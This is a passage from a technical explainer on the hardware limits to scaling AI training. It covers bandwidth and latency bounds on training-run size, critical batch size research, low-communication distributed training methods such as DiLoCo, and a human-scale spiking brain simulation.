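(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

If Falcon's 8-stage pipeline handled the whole batch as one piece, each GPU would be idle 7/8 of the time. Splitting the batch into 32 microbatches reduces the idle share to 7/39, or 18%. A developer can reduce it further by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, so each microbatch goes through the pipeline several times. Four groups per GPU would cut the idle share to about 5%, but the GPUs would have to pass vectors to each other about four times as often.

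A newer schedule removes the idle time. In the backward pass, earlier layers wait only for the gradient of the activations, so a GPU can postpone calculating the gradient of the parameters until it would otherwise be idle. The schedule needs about twice as much memory and at least 2p − 1 microbatches, which is 15 for Falcon.

Splitting a batch into more microbatches also makes each one smaller. The GPU has to read its parameters from memory again for each microbatch, so memory bandwidth limits a pipeline with too many of them.

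### The largest run that keeps the chips busy

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these costs to estimate how large a training run can get before data movement seriously lowers utilization, the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips achieve. Their formula for the largest efficient run is

T = (1 ÷ 960E) × [(b ÷ L) × C × t ÷ (d′² × b′)]² MAC

where

- T is the total arithmetic in the run, in MAC (two FLOP each)
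- E is the number of experts per block, or 1 for a model without experts
- b is the batch size in tokens
- L is the number of blocks
- C is the number of MAC one GPU can perform per second
- t is the length of the run in seconds
- d′ is the side of the smallest square piece of a matrix that a GPU can work on efficiently
- b′ is the smallest number of tokens a GPU can efficiently process at once.

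Network bandwidth determines d′. For each group of b′ tokens, a GPU does two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, or 6d′²b′ MAC. It also takes part in four all-reduces and receives about 2d′b′ numbers in each. If it can receive B_net numbers per second, arithmetic and communication take the same time when

d′ = 4C ÷ 3B_net

Memory bandwidth determines b′. The GPU must add each new gradient to a stored one, so it reads and writes d′² numbers for every d′²b′ MACs. If it can read B_mem numbers per second and write just as many at the same time, memory access and computation take equal time when b′ = C ÷ B_mem.

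The rest of the derivation takes four steps.

1. Split the model as finely as possible: L pipeline stages, E groups of experts, and (d_model × d_ff) ÷ d′² pieces per matrix. A pipeline of L stages needs about 2L microbatches to avoid idle time, so the batch has room for b ÷ (2LEb′) copies of the model.
2. Multiply these four numbers to find the largest useful number of GPUs. Since N = 2LE × d_model × d_ff, the answer is bN ÷ (4LEd′²b′).
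3. Multiply by C × t to find how much arithmetic those GPUs can do during the run.
4. Set this equal to the arithmetic the model needs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that about 20 training tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed amount of computing, a result known as the Chinchilla rule. At 3 MAC per active parameter per token, the run needs 60N² ÷ E. Solving for N gives (b ÷ L) × C × t ÷ (240d′²b′), and putting this back into 60N² ÷ E gives the formula.

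Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply the formula to nodes, which are machines with eight GPUs each, because the links between nodes are the slowest. A DGX A100 node, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, performs 1.25 × 10¹⁵ MAC per second. Each second, it can receive 10¹¹ 16-bit numbers from the network and read 3.1 × 10¹² from memory, so d′ is about 16,700 and b′ about 400. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and three months (7.9 million seconds), the expression in square brackets is about 3.5 × 10¹⁵. Squaring it and dividing by 960 gives 1.3 × 10²⁸ MAC, or about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The model would have about 15 trillion parameters, and the cluster would have more than ten million GPUs.

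The H100 node that followed is 3.2 times as fast at arithmetic, yet its limit is lower, about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Substituting the expressions for d′ and b′ into the formula shows why. With everything else fixed, T is proportional to

B_net⁴ × B_mem² ÷ C⁴

A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth would have a limit 16 times lower, because it needs much larger pieces of work to stay busy. The H100 node has twice the network bandwidth and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth of the A100 node, which isn't quite enough to make up for its faster arithmetic, so its limit is lower. It could still do the A100's largest run, but some of its extra speed would go unused.

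The two authors also wrote a simulator that searches for the best combination of splits and includes details the formula leaves out. They put the limit where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models without experts, the simulator gives limits of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ for the H100, which agree with the formula. For models with experts, the limits are 2 × 10²⁹ and 7 × 10²⁸. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the simulated chips never fail and the routing always gives every expert the same number of tokens.

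### What moves the limit

Most quantities in the formula are squared or raised to the fourth power, so modest changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. The table starts from the simulated H100 limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model without experts. The first three changes are calculated from the formula, and the others come from simulations by Epoch AI and by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

| Change | New limit (FLOP) |
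|---|---|
| Six months of training instead of three | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Half as many blocks | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Batch grows as tokens^0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch grows as compute^0.33 | 3 × 10³³ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and ten times shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ |

Training time can only be extended a little. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last more than six months, because in a longer run, newer hardware and software could make the model obsolete before its release.

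Training on fewer tokens per parameter would raise the limit, but the model would learn less from the same amount of computing. Developers often use more tokens per parameter instead, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter. At that ratio, the limit would be about one-fourteenth of what it is under the Chinchilla rule.

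The biggest uncertainty is how fast the batch can grow. Beyond a critical batch size, larger batches barely reduce the number of updates needed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this critical size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so their simulation uses a batch of about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They also assume that models get deeper at nearly the same rate, so the ratio of batch size to number of layers, b ÷ L, hardly changes.

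The evidence for both assumptions is thin. The depth rule is a curve fitted to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and they didn't test whether other depths would work as well. Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured faster growth in batch size than assumed, which raises the limit to 3 × 10³⁰. Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) reported that batch size grows with roughly the cube root of compute. This raises the simulated limit by about five orders of magnitude, although the formula alone gives about three. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that result "rather optimistic", partly because many of DeepSeek's models had more training data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

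A limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is therefore reasonable for H100 nodes under cautious assumptions, but it isn't a physical barrier. Two credible measurements of how batch size grows would change the limit by factors of 150 and 150,000.

### Racks of 72 chips

NVIDIA's fast links connect eight GPUs in an H100 node and 72 in a Vera Rubin rack, while Google's grid connects 1,024 TPUs. Between the H100 and Vera Rubin, each GPU's bandwidth to the rest of the site also rose from 0.05 to 0.225 TB/s in each direction.

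Larger groups help because the GPUs can do more of the bandwidth-intensive tensor-parallel exchanges over fast links. In the formula, a node with nine times as many identical GPUs has nine times the arithmetic, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth, so its limit is 9² = 81 times as high.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph include one system of this kind, the H100 SuperPOD, whose nodes have 4.5 times the usual network bandwidth. Considering bandwidth alone, this raises the limit on a training run from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Part of the gain comes from splitting the model into pieces small enough to fit in on-chip memory, so they no longer need frequent transfers to and from HBM. But a SuperPOD joins only 32 nodes, and a 10³⁴ FLOP run would need links this fast across a vastly larger cluster.

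The following limits for Vera Rubin are new calculations, not published results. They use the same formula and the specifications quoted above, and assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks, a three-month training run and no experts. The calculation treats each GPU separately for the links inside the rack, and treats the whole rack as one large GPU for the network between racks. The lower figure in each row is the limit that applies.

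| Arithmetic | Data exchanged and stored | Limit from links in the rack | Limit from network between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 8 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The links inside the rack now limit training more than the network between nodes, which was the bottleneck for the A100 and H100. In the first two rows, the delay of each operation matters more than bandwidth and limits efficient runs to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

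The last row is much lower because 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin is more than four times as fast as 16-bit, while the amount of data stays the same. Training software that uses 8-bit multiplication often keeps gradients and some other data in larger formats, so real runs probably fall between the second and third rows. A developer who hits the lower limit can still train a larger model, but not at the full 8-bit speed.

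The formula may also overestimate the limit for systems with such fast links. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with NVLink speed between all GPUs, the limit was 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several times below what delay alone would allow. A reasonable range for current racks is 10²⁹ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or roughly 5 to 150 times the H100 limit. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP is well below that range. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, it would take about 790,000 Rubin GPUs, or 11,000 racks, for three months.

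### Training across several sites

A developer may not have that many chips in one place. *Agora* (2026) lists three things ordinary large-scale training depends on: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Distant sites may have none of these, and the links between sites are usually too slow to exchange all gradients at every update.

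The main alternative is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the start of the round and treat the result like a gradient in a second, "outer" update. This update also carries over some of the previous outer updates, a technique called momentum, which works much better than just averaging the parameters.

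If the sites exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls 100-fold, but each exchange sends all its data at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times, and the sites can keep training while the data travel. The sites must still stay synchronized, so a failure at one delays the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't require groups of chips, called learners, to wait for each other. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back the result. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and each learner exchanged one per step, so each fragment was synchronized every 24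 steps.

A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners averaged 69.8 in text tests, compared with 70.1 for an ordinary run, and 58.8 in vision tests, compared with 58.7. The paper reports similarly close results for models of up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

Results after fine-tuning were less consistent. The 5-billion-parameter model scored 18.6 instead of 21.4 on a test of knowledge, but 35.4 instead of 23.8 on school mathematics. Large differences in opposite directions suggest that the tests are noisy at this model size, so a penalty of a few points could go unnoticed.

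The model's quality can depend heavily on how long the central program waits for learners before combining fragments. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, the program at first combined fragments as soon as any one learner was ready, and the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Letting the program wait up to one step for more learners brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

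Decoupling also helps with hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, ordinary training spent 58% of the time on useful work, even when it could drop the failed part and continue. Using eight separate learners raised this to 88%. Douillard's (2026) general-audience post, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives 27% for ordinary training, but that figure matches a version that can't continue without the failed chips.

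According to the post, Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with ordinary synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s instead of 198 Gb/s.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet. They used up to 20 machines at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. The machines exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to 2 bits, and added the rest to its next update. This made the updates 146 times smaller than full 32-bit gradients.

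According to Covenant's team, the machines trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time training. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, the figure was about 82%. But Covenant's figure is hard to reconcile with the quoted download limit of 500 megabits per second. Each compressed update is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The numbers fit if the limit applied to each GPU instead of each machine.

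Covenant had no matching training run in a data centre, so the effect of slow links on its quality is unknown. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored lower than Llama, with 75.9 against 80.4. Differences in training data could explain either result. The comparison does show that the method works at this size. That was less clear from an earlier internet-trained model, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, whose MMLU score of 24.2 is no better than guessing.

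*DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a system for training models with more than 100 billion parameters and claims a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary training on the same slow links. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) save memory as well as traffic by having each machine train only some of the model's experts. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate GPUs connected over the internet, and report that it performs about as well as conventionally trained models with similar computing budgets.

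Results for DiLoCo have been mixed. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies compare only how well models predict text, not how they perform on tasks after fine-tuning. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that their own DiLoCo variant did worse than ordinary training. But the review *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo improved with model size and sometimes beat ordinary training. If that trend continues, the penalty at large scale could be small. However, the largest direct comparison by Google's team used a model with 9 billion parameters, and even Covenant's run used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 20,000 times less than 10²⁸.

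Bandwidth between sites should not prevent much larger runs. Suppose several sites train a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens in three months, with a combined batch of 4 million tokens. Each step would take about 3 seconds. If each site sends a 24th of the parameters per step in 16-bit format, it needs about 210 Gb/s in each direction. This is far more than Google used in its test, but only about an eighth of what a single Rubin GPU can send over its network connection.

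However, spreading a run over more sites doesn't automatically raise the limit on its size. The limit comes mainly from traffic within each copy of the model and from the size of the batch, while DiLoCo reduces the traffic between copies. The limit would rise only if the sites together could make good use of more tokens per step than ordinary training can. Epoch AI's limits assume ordinary gradient descent, in which every copy starts each step with the same parameters, so they don't show whether DiLoCo would make that possible.

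## Delay between chips and the steps that must run in sequence

More chips shorten a job only if its parts can run at the same time. In training, a layer needs the output of the layer before it, and an update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced. A developer can spread each layer over more chips, but each layer and each update still takes some minimum time, however many chips share it. Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of a job has to run in order, no number of chips can make the whole job more than 100 times faster.

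Latency sets the minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications on an A100 with NVIDIA's standard software and found that even tiny ones took about 4.5 microseconds (µs). The chips must then combine their results. A single message over InfiniBand, a common network between machines, takes about 1 µs, and an all-reduce among eight GPUs in one machine takes about 10 µs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 µs in total for a multiplication and the exchange of results that follows.

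This hardly matters today, because one multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B kept a GPU busy for about a millisecond. But under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times as much computing has ten times as many parameters and tokens. If the batch size stays the same, it also has ten times as many updates, and each must finish in a tenth of the time for the run to take no longer.

### Adding chips when bandwidth or latency is the limit

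A cluster short of bandwidth still gains from extra chips, because each adds its own memory and network connection. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization then falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, depending on how many ways the developer divides the work. Ten times as many GPUs would do about 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work per second, so a developer can get past a bandwidth limit by buying more GPUs.

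When latency is the limit, using ten times as many GPUs doesn't finish the work any sooner. Each GPU does a tenth of the arithmetic and spends the rest of the time waiting.

### The largest run that fits into three months

In the forward pass, the program uses the two large matrices in each block one after the other. In the backward pass, the gradient of the activations goes through the same two matrices in reverse. Calculating the gradient of the parameters can wait, so it adds no delay. A model with L blocks therefore needs at least 4L operations in sequence per update. If each takes at least t_L, and the run processes D tokens in batches of b, then

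training time ≥ 4 × L × t_L × (D ÷ b)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 100 blocks, 9 µs, a batch of 4 million tokens and three months of training.

1. Each update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 µs = 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months, or 7.9 million seconds, has room for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens each, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
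5. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Under these assumptions, no number of chips could finish a larger run in time. This limit is about a thousand times the run size at which H100 clusters start to lose efficiency, and nine times the latency limit on efficient runs, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit on efficient runs is lower because they have to keep a full pipeline busy. To do that, each GPU processes 2L microbatches per update and does six multiplications for each, which makes 12L operations in sequence instead of 4L. Each update therefore takes three times as long, so the largest model that can be trained in time is a third the size and needs a ninth of the computing.

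A developer would probably run out of money before reaching the latency limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024. A run at the latency limit would cost more than $20 trillion at the same prices.

### How much shorter the delays could get

The maximum number of parameters that can be trained in the available time is inversely proportional to t_L, and training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Cutting t_L tenfold, to 0.9 µs, would therefore raise the limit on training compute a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP.

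Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that better interconnects could achieve more than that. A delay of 0.9 µs is only several times as long as a chip takes to fetch data from its own main memory, yet it would have to cover an exchange between machines. Light travels about 180 metres through optical fibre in 0.9 µs, so chips that share a matrix would have to be closer together than that even if switching and arithmetic took no time.

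Latency has improved slowly. Epoch AI finds that it has improved less than any other relevant measure of hardware performance since NVIDIA's V100 came out in 2017. The starting figure of 9 µs may also be too low for a very large cluster, because with one common method the delay of an all-reduce grows with the logarithm of the number of machines. A different network layout could avoid this.

### Why larger batches stop helping

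Larger batches would also raise the limit, because training on the same tokens would then take fewer updates. But they help only up to the critical batch size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) traces the critical batch size to noise in the gradient.

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible training text. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise, and averaging over twice as many tokens makes an update almost twice as useful. With a very large batch, the noise has nearly gone. Two different batches would give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic for little gain. Their formula for the fall in loss from one update is

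fall in loss = largest possible fall ÷ (1 + B_noise ÷ b)

The noise scale, B_noise, is the batch size at which an update reduces the loss by half the maximum possible amount. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across individual examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

Over a whole run, the formula leads to a trade-off between tokens and updates:

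tokens needed = fewest possible × (1 + b ÷ B_crit)

updates needed = fewest possible × (1 + B_crit ÷ b)

B_crit is the critical batch size, which the theory expects to be close to the noise scale.

| Batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Updates, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |

Even an unlimited batch size only halves the number of updates needed at the critical batch size. The limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP ignores the extra tokens that large batches require. If the critical batch size is 4 million tokens, and 20 tokens per parameter is enough only with small batches, a run at the critical batch size needs 40 tokens per parameter. This halves the size of the largest model and lowers the limit to about 1 × 10³¹ FLOP.

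### What newer studies measure

McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude on eight tasks, from recognizing digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also grew as the loss fell, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's sixth-root rule for the critical batch builds on that growth. A model closer to the best achievable loss needs more examples to determine which way to improve, and the gap to that loss shrinks with roughly the sixth root of compute.

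More recent experiments on language models suggest that the critical batch grows faster, and that the amount of data causes this growth. Zhang's rule, D^0.47, comes from tests on a model with 302 million parameters. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, fitted a curve of loss against data for each batch size, and used the curves to find how many tokens each batch size needed to reach the same loss. Their exponent was 0.46, or about 0.5 when they included their larger runs. Model size made no difference. The two teams used different data, model designs and training schedules, so their agreement is good evidence for the sizes they tested. When data grow in proportion to parameters, both results mean that the critical batch grows with roughly the fourth root of training compute.

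*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fits a public set of training runs with a formula that has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of updates. In this formula, too, the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size.

DeepSeek's cube-root rule, under which batches grow even faster, describes the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. The critical batch size is usually larger because it allows some waste of tokens in return for fewer updates. Bergsma and colleagues find that DeepSeek's recommended batches mostly lie between the optimal and critical sizes. The rule is therefore weak evidence about how far batches can grow before they stop saving time.

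In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that growth will continue. They took copies of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. For both models, this size rose quickly early in training and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens). The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, which undermines the theory behind the sixth-root rule.

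At the scale of these models, the plateau is consistent with the power law. For a run of 600 billion tokens, the length Merrill and colleagues cite, Zhang's law gives a batch of about 8 million tokens, within a factor of about two of the plateau. The two would differ clearly only in much larger runs. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the growth they observed would produce a square-root law. They also used their measurements to increase the batch size during training, starting small, which gave the smaller model a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates.

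The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, may also matter. Most of these experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Schaipp, citing work by the company Essential AI, notes that the newer optimizer Muon allows larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested a method that holds the overall size of each matrix fixed. In runs of 10.4 billion tokens, batches of up to 2 million tokens changed the lowest loss by no more than 0.004, whereas Zhang's law gives a critical size of about 1.2 million. The comparison is loose because the two studies define the critical size differently, and the newer one didn't measure how it grows with data. Optimizers that use the curvature of the loss could in principle allow much larger batches, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it unclear whether such optimizers will ever be practical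 for the largest runs.

### The limit with faster batch growth

The limit depends on the ratio b ÷ L. If this ratio grows as training compute to the power α, then Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula becomes

T_limit = T₀ × (2.3 × 10³¹ ÷ T₀)^(1 ÷ (1 − 2α))

where T₀ is the size of a reference run, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens. For the rule D^0.47, the batch grows as compute^0.235. Depth in the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained grew as about compute^0.135, so α is 0.10 and the limit is 2 × 10³³ FLOP. The cube-root result below comes from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, and the other rows are new calculations with the same formula.

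| How batch size and depth grow | Latency limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Batch stays at 17 million tokens, depth grows | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch and depth grow at the same rate | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Batch grows as compute^(1/6), depth grows | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Batch grows as tokens^0.47, depth grows | 2 × 10³³ |
| Batch grows as compute^(1/6), depth stays at 100 | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Batch grows as compute^0.33, depth grows | 3 × 10³⁶ |

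The fourth row has the best experimental support, but it extrapolates to a run of almost 10¹⁷ tokens, roughly a million times as many as in the largest experiments in *Power Lines*, with a batch of about 800 million tokens. Zhang's own coefficient starts from a batch larger than 4 million tokens and would raise the limit by another factor of ten.

Reaching even the lowest limit in the table would cost over $5 trillion at 2024 rental prices. The run in the last row would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Computing would have to become far cheaper before latency could be the first thing to stop a conventional training run.

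### Wider and shallower models

A model with half as many blocks needs half as many sequential operations per update, so its limit is four times as high. To keep the same number of parameters, the developer has to make each block wider. Wider matrices are also easier to split among chips.

Nobody knows how far the number of layers can be cut without making the model worse. The depth curve that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to Hoffmann's models puts the number of layers at 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27. For a model of 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this gives about 790 layers, so the 100 blocks in the basic calculation are already few. With only 100 blocks, the model's vectors would need about 740,000 entries, compared with around ten thousand in large models today. The basic limit is still reasonable if batch size grows along with depth, because their effects on the limit then cancel out.

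With the batch and depth unchanged, a mixture-of-experts model that uses one of E experts per token has a limit E times lower. More experts raise the limit only if they let the batch grow faster than the square root of E. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found no evidence to settle whether this happens.

### Longer runs, fewer tokens and asynchronous updates

The limit grows with the square of the training time. A six-month training run, about the longest that developers do, would raise the limit to about 9 × 10³¹ FLOP.

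Training on fewer tokens per parameter also reduces the number of updates, and using ten instead of 20 doubles the limit. Epoch AI considers this an implausible way around the limit because it wastes computing, but a developer in a hurry might do it anyway. Bergsma and colleagues find that if training time depends only on the number of updates, large models trained on relatively few tokens reach a given loss sooner, though they use more FLOP. When time also depends on the amount of arithmetic, as in ordinary data-parallel training, smaller models trained on more tokens do better.

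A more radical option is asynchronous training, in which chips don't wait for every update. Some calculate gradients from slightly old parameters while others are already changing them. Epoch AI's limit assumes that chips wait for each update, so it doesn't apply directly to asynchronous training.

The best evidence so far comes from Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, in which groups of chips trained without waiting for one another. Each group still ran its own layers and updates in sequence. The experiments didn't test whether many groups can reach the same loss with fewer updates each than one group needs at a very large batch size, which would be necessary to get past the latency limit.

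### The speed of a single copy

Latency also limits how fast a trained model can reason. To write a token, a model with 100 blocks has to do at least 200 matrix multiplications in sequence. At 9 µs each, they take 1.8 milliseconds, so one copy can write at most about 560 tokens per second. At that rate, a chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long takes at least three minutes. Spreading the model over more chips raises the speed limit set by memory bandwidth, but not the one set by latency.

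Better software and links could reduce the delay, and a tenfold cut would allow about 5,600 tokens per second. Developers can also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them in a single pass, which saves time when the predictions are right. Without these improvements, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model, but no copy finishes its chain of reasoning sooner. The extra copies help most with work that divides into independent parts.

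This limit affects reinforcement learning much sooner than ordinary training. If every update has to wait for new attempts of 100,000 tokens, only about 44,000 updates fit in three months, compared with 2.2 billion in the calculation for ordinary training. Training on slightly outdated attempts allows more updates, but longer attempts are more outdated.

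## Simulating brains neuron by neuron

A brain simulation also has to compute its time steps in order, because each step depends on earlier ones. With the usual step of a tenth of a millisecond, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. Neuroscientists measure speed with the real-time factor, the number of seconds of computing needed for one second of simulated activity. A factor of 10 means the simulation runs ten times slower than a living brain, and a factor below 1 means it runs faster.

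### One step of simulated time

The simulator divides the neurons among many processes, which are copies of the program that run side by side, each with its own memory. In every step, each process updates its own neurons and sends the identity numbers of those that fired to every process that holds any of their targets. At three spikes per neuron per second, only about one neuron in 3,300 fires in each step. Each process then delivers the spikes it has received to its own neurons. Each neuron has an input slot for each coming step, so a synapse with a longer delay adds to a later slot.

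The process starts the next step only after it has received every spike that could affect that step. Otherwise, a neuron could miss an input and fail to fire.

An ordinary processor can update the neurons' voltages efficiently because they are stored next to each other in memory and all go through the same equations. Delivering spikes efficiently is much harder. Which neurons will fire isn't known in advance, so the processor can't fetch their synapse lists ahead of time, and those lists are scattered across memory. Each synapse then adds one small number to a target neuron, whose data may be in yet another part of memory.

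Brain simulations also have no good equivalent of the batches that make matrix multiplication efficient. A researcher could run many copies of a brain with the same wiring, but two copies would rarely need the same synapse list in the same step, because so few neurons fire at once.

### The human-scale run on LineShine

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as in a human brain. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1% of those nodes' peak speed. By comparison, *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that LineShine reached 80% of its peak speed on the test used to rank supercomputers, which solves a large, dense system of equations.

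The team built the model from magnetic resonance scans. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. The model has 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion in the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum. The team used a second type of scan, which tracks how water moves through tissue, to estimate the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The program then used these probabilities to draw individual synapses at random. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, a simple type with one main voltage.

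The run used 16 processes per node, or about 295,000 in all. On average, a process broadcast 357 bytes of spikes at a time to about 19,000 other processes. Network links typically need packets of 4 to 8 KB to approach full speed, so messages this small would use about 4.4% of the bandwidth of a link that needs 8 KB.

CerebroSim solves this by forwarding messages through intermediate processes. It arranges the processes in a virtual three-dimensional grid, and each process exchanges data only with those on the three grid lines that pass through it. With 295,000 processes, each would have about 200 partners instead of 19,000. A process packs everything it sends to the same partner into one large message. The partner keeps the spikes it needs, repacks the rest and sends them on.

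A spike in the model takes 76 steps on average to reach its target, although the shortest delay is a single step. CerebroSim also uses these delays to schedule communication. It sends urgent spikes first, then sends those due later while the processors continue with other work. In tests, the complete simulation performed 59 to 262% better with this method than with standard collective communication, in which every process receives many spikes it doesn't need and has to discard.

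Within each process, dozens of processor cores deliver spikes at the same time. If two of them add to the same neuron's input at once, one addition can overwrite the other. Many simulators prevent this with locks, which let only one core change a value at a time and make the others wait. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to one thread (a stream of instructions that runs on a core). Every thread scans the full list of incoming spikes but processes only the synapses onto its own neurons, so no two threads write to the same place. The repeated scanning takes less time than waiting for locks did.

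### Making synapses again instead of storing them

In a simulation of 86 billion neurons, even an index of the synapses can be too large to fit in memory. An ordinary index has one entry for every neuron that could send a spike, so at 4 bytes per entry it takes 344 GB. A node running 16 processes, each with its own index, would need 5.5 TB, but a LineShine node has 64 GB of HBM and 512 GB of ordinary memory.

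Most of those entries would be empty. A process holds about 340 million synapses on average, so at most 0.4% of all neurons can have a target in it. CerebroSim lists only the neurons that do. In a test on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions, the shorter index cut total memory use by 35%.

CerebroSim can also regenerate synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. A pseudo-random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. When a neuron fires, the program calculates a seed from the neuron's identity number and other fixed information, then uses it to regenerate the targets, strengths and delays of the neuron's synapses. In the same test, this reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original amount, and Feng and colleagues report almost no effect on running time. LineShine has spare capacity for the extra arithmetic because spike delivery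 is limited mainly by memory.

The table shows how much memory several machines have for each synapse, whether or not the simulation uses all of it. The figure for JUPITER, a German supercomputer, assumes about 24,000 GPUs with 96 GB each.

| Simulation | Synapses | Fast memory per synapse | Including ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim, 18,432 nodes | 100 trillion | 12 bytes | 106 bytes |
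| CerebroSim, 4,608 nodes | 100 trillion | 3 bytes | 26.5 bytes |
| NEST GPU, 1,024 GPUs | 2.59 trillion | 25 bytes | not calculated |
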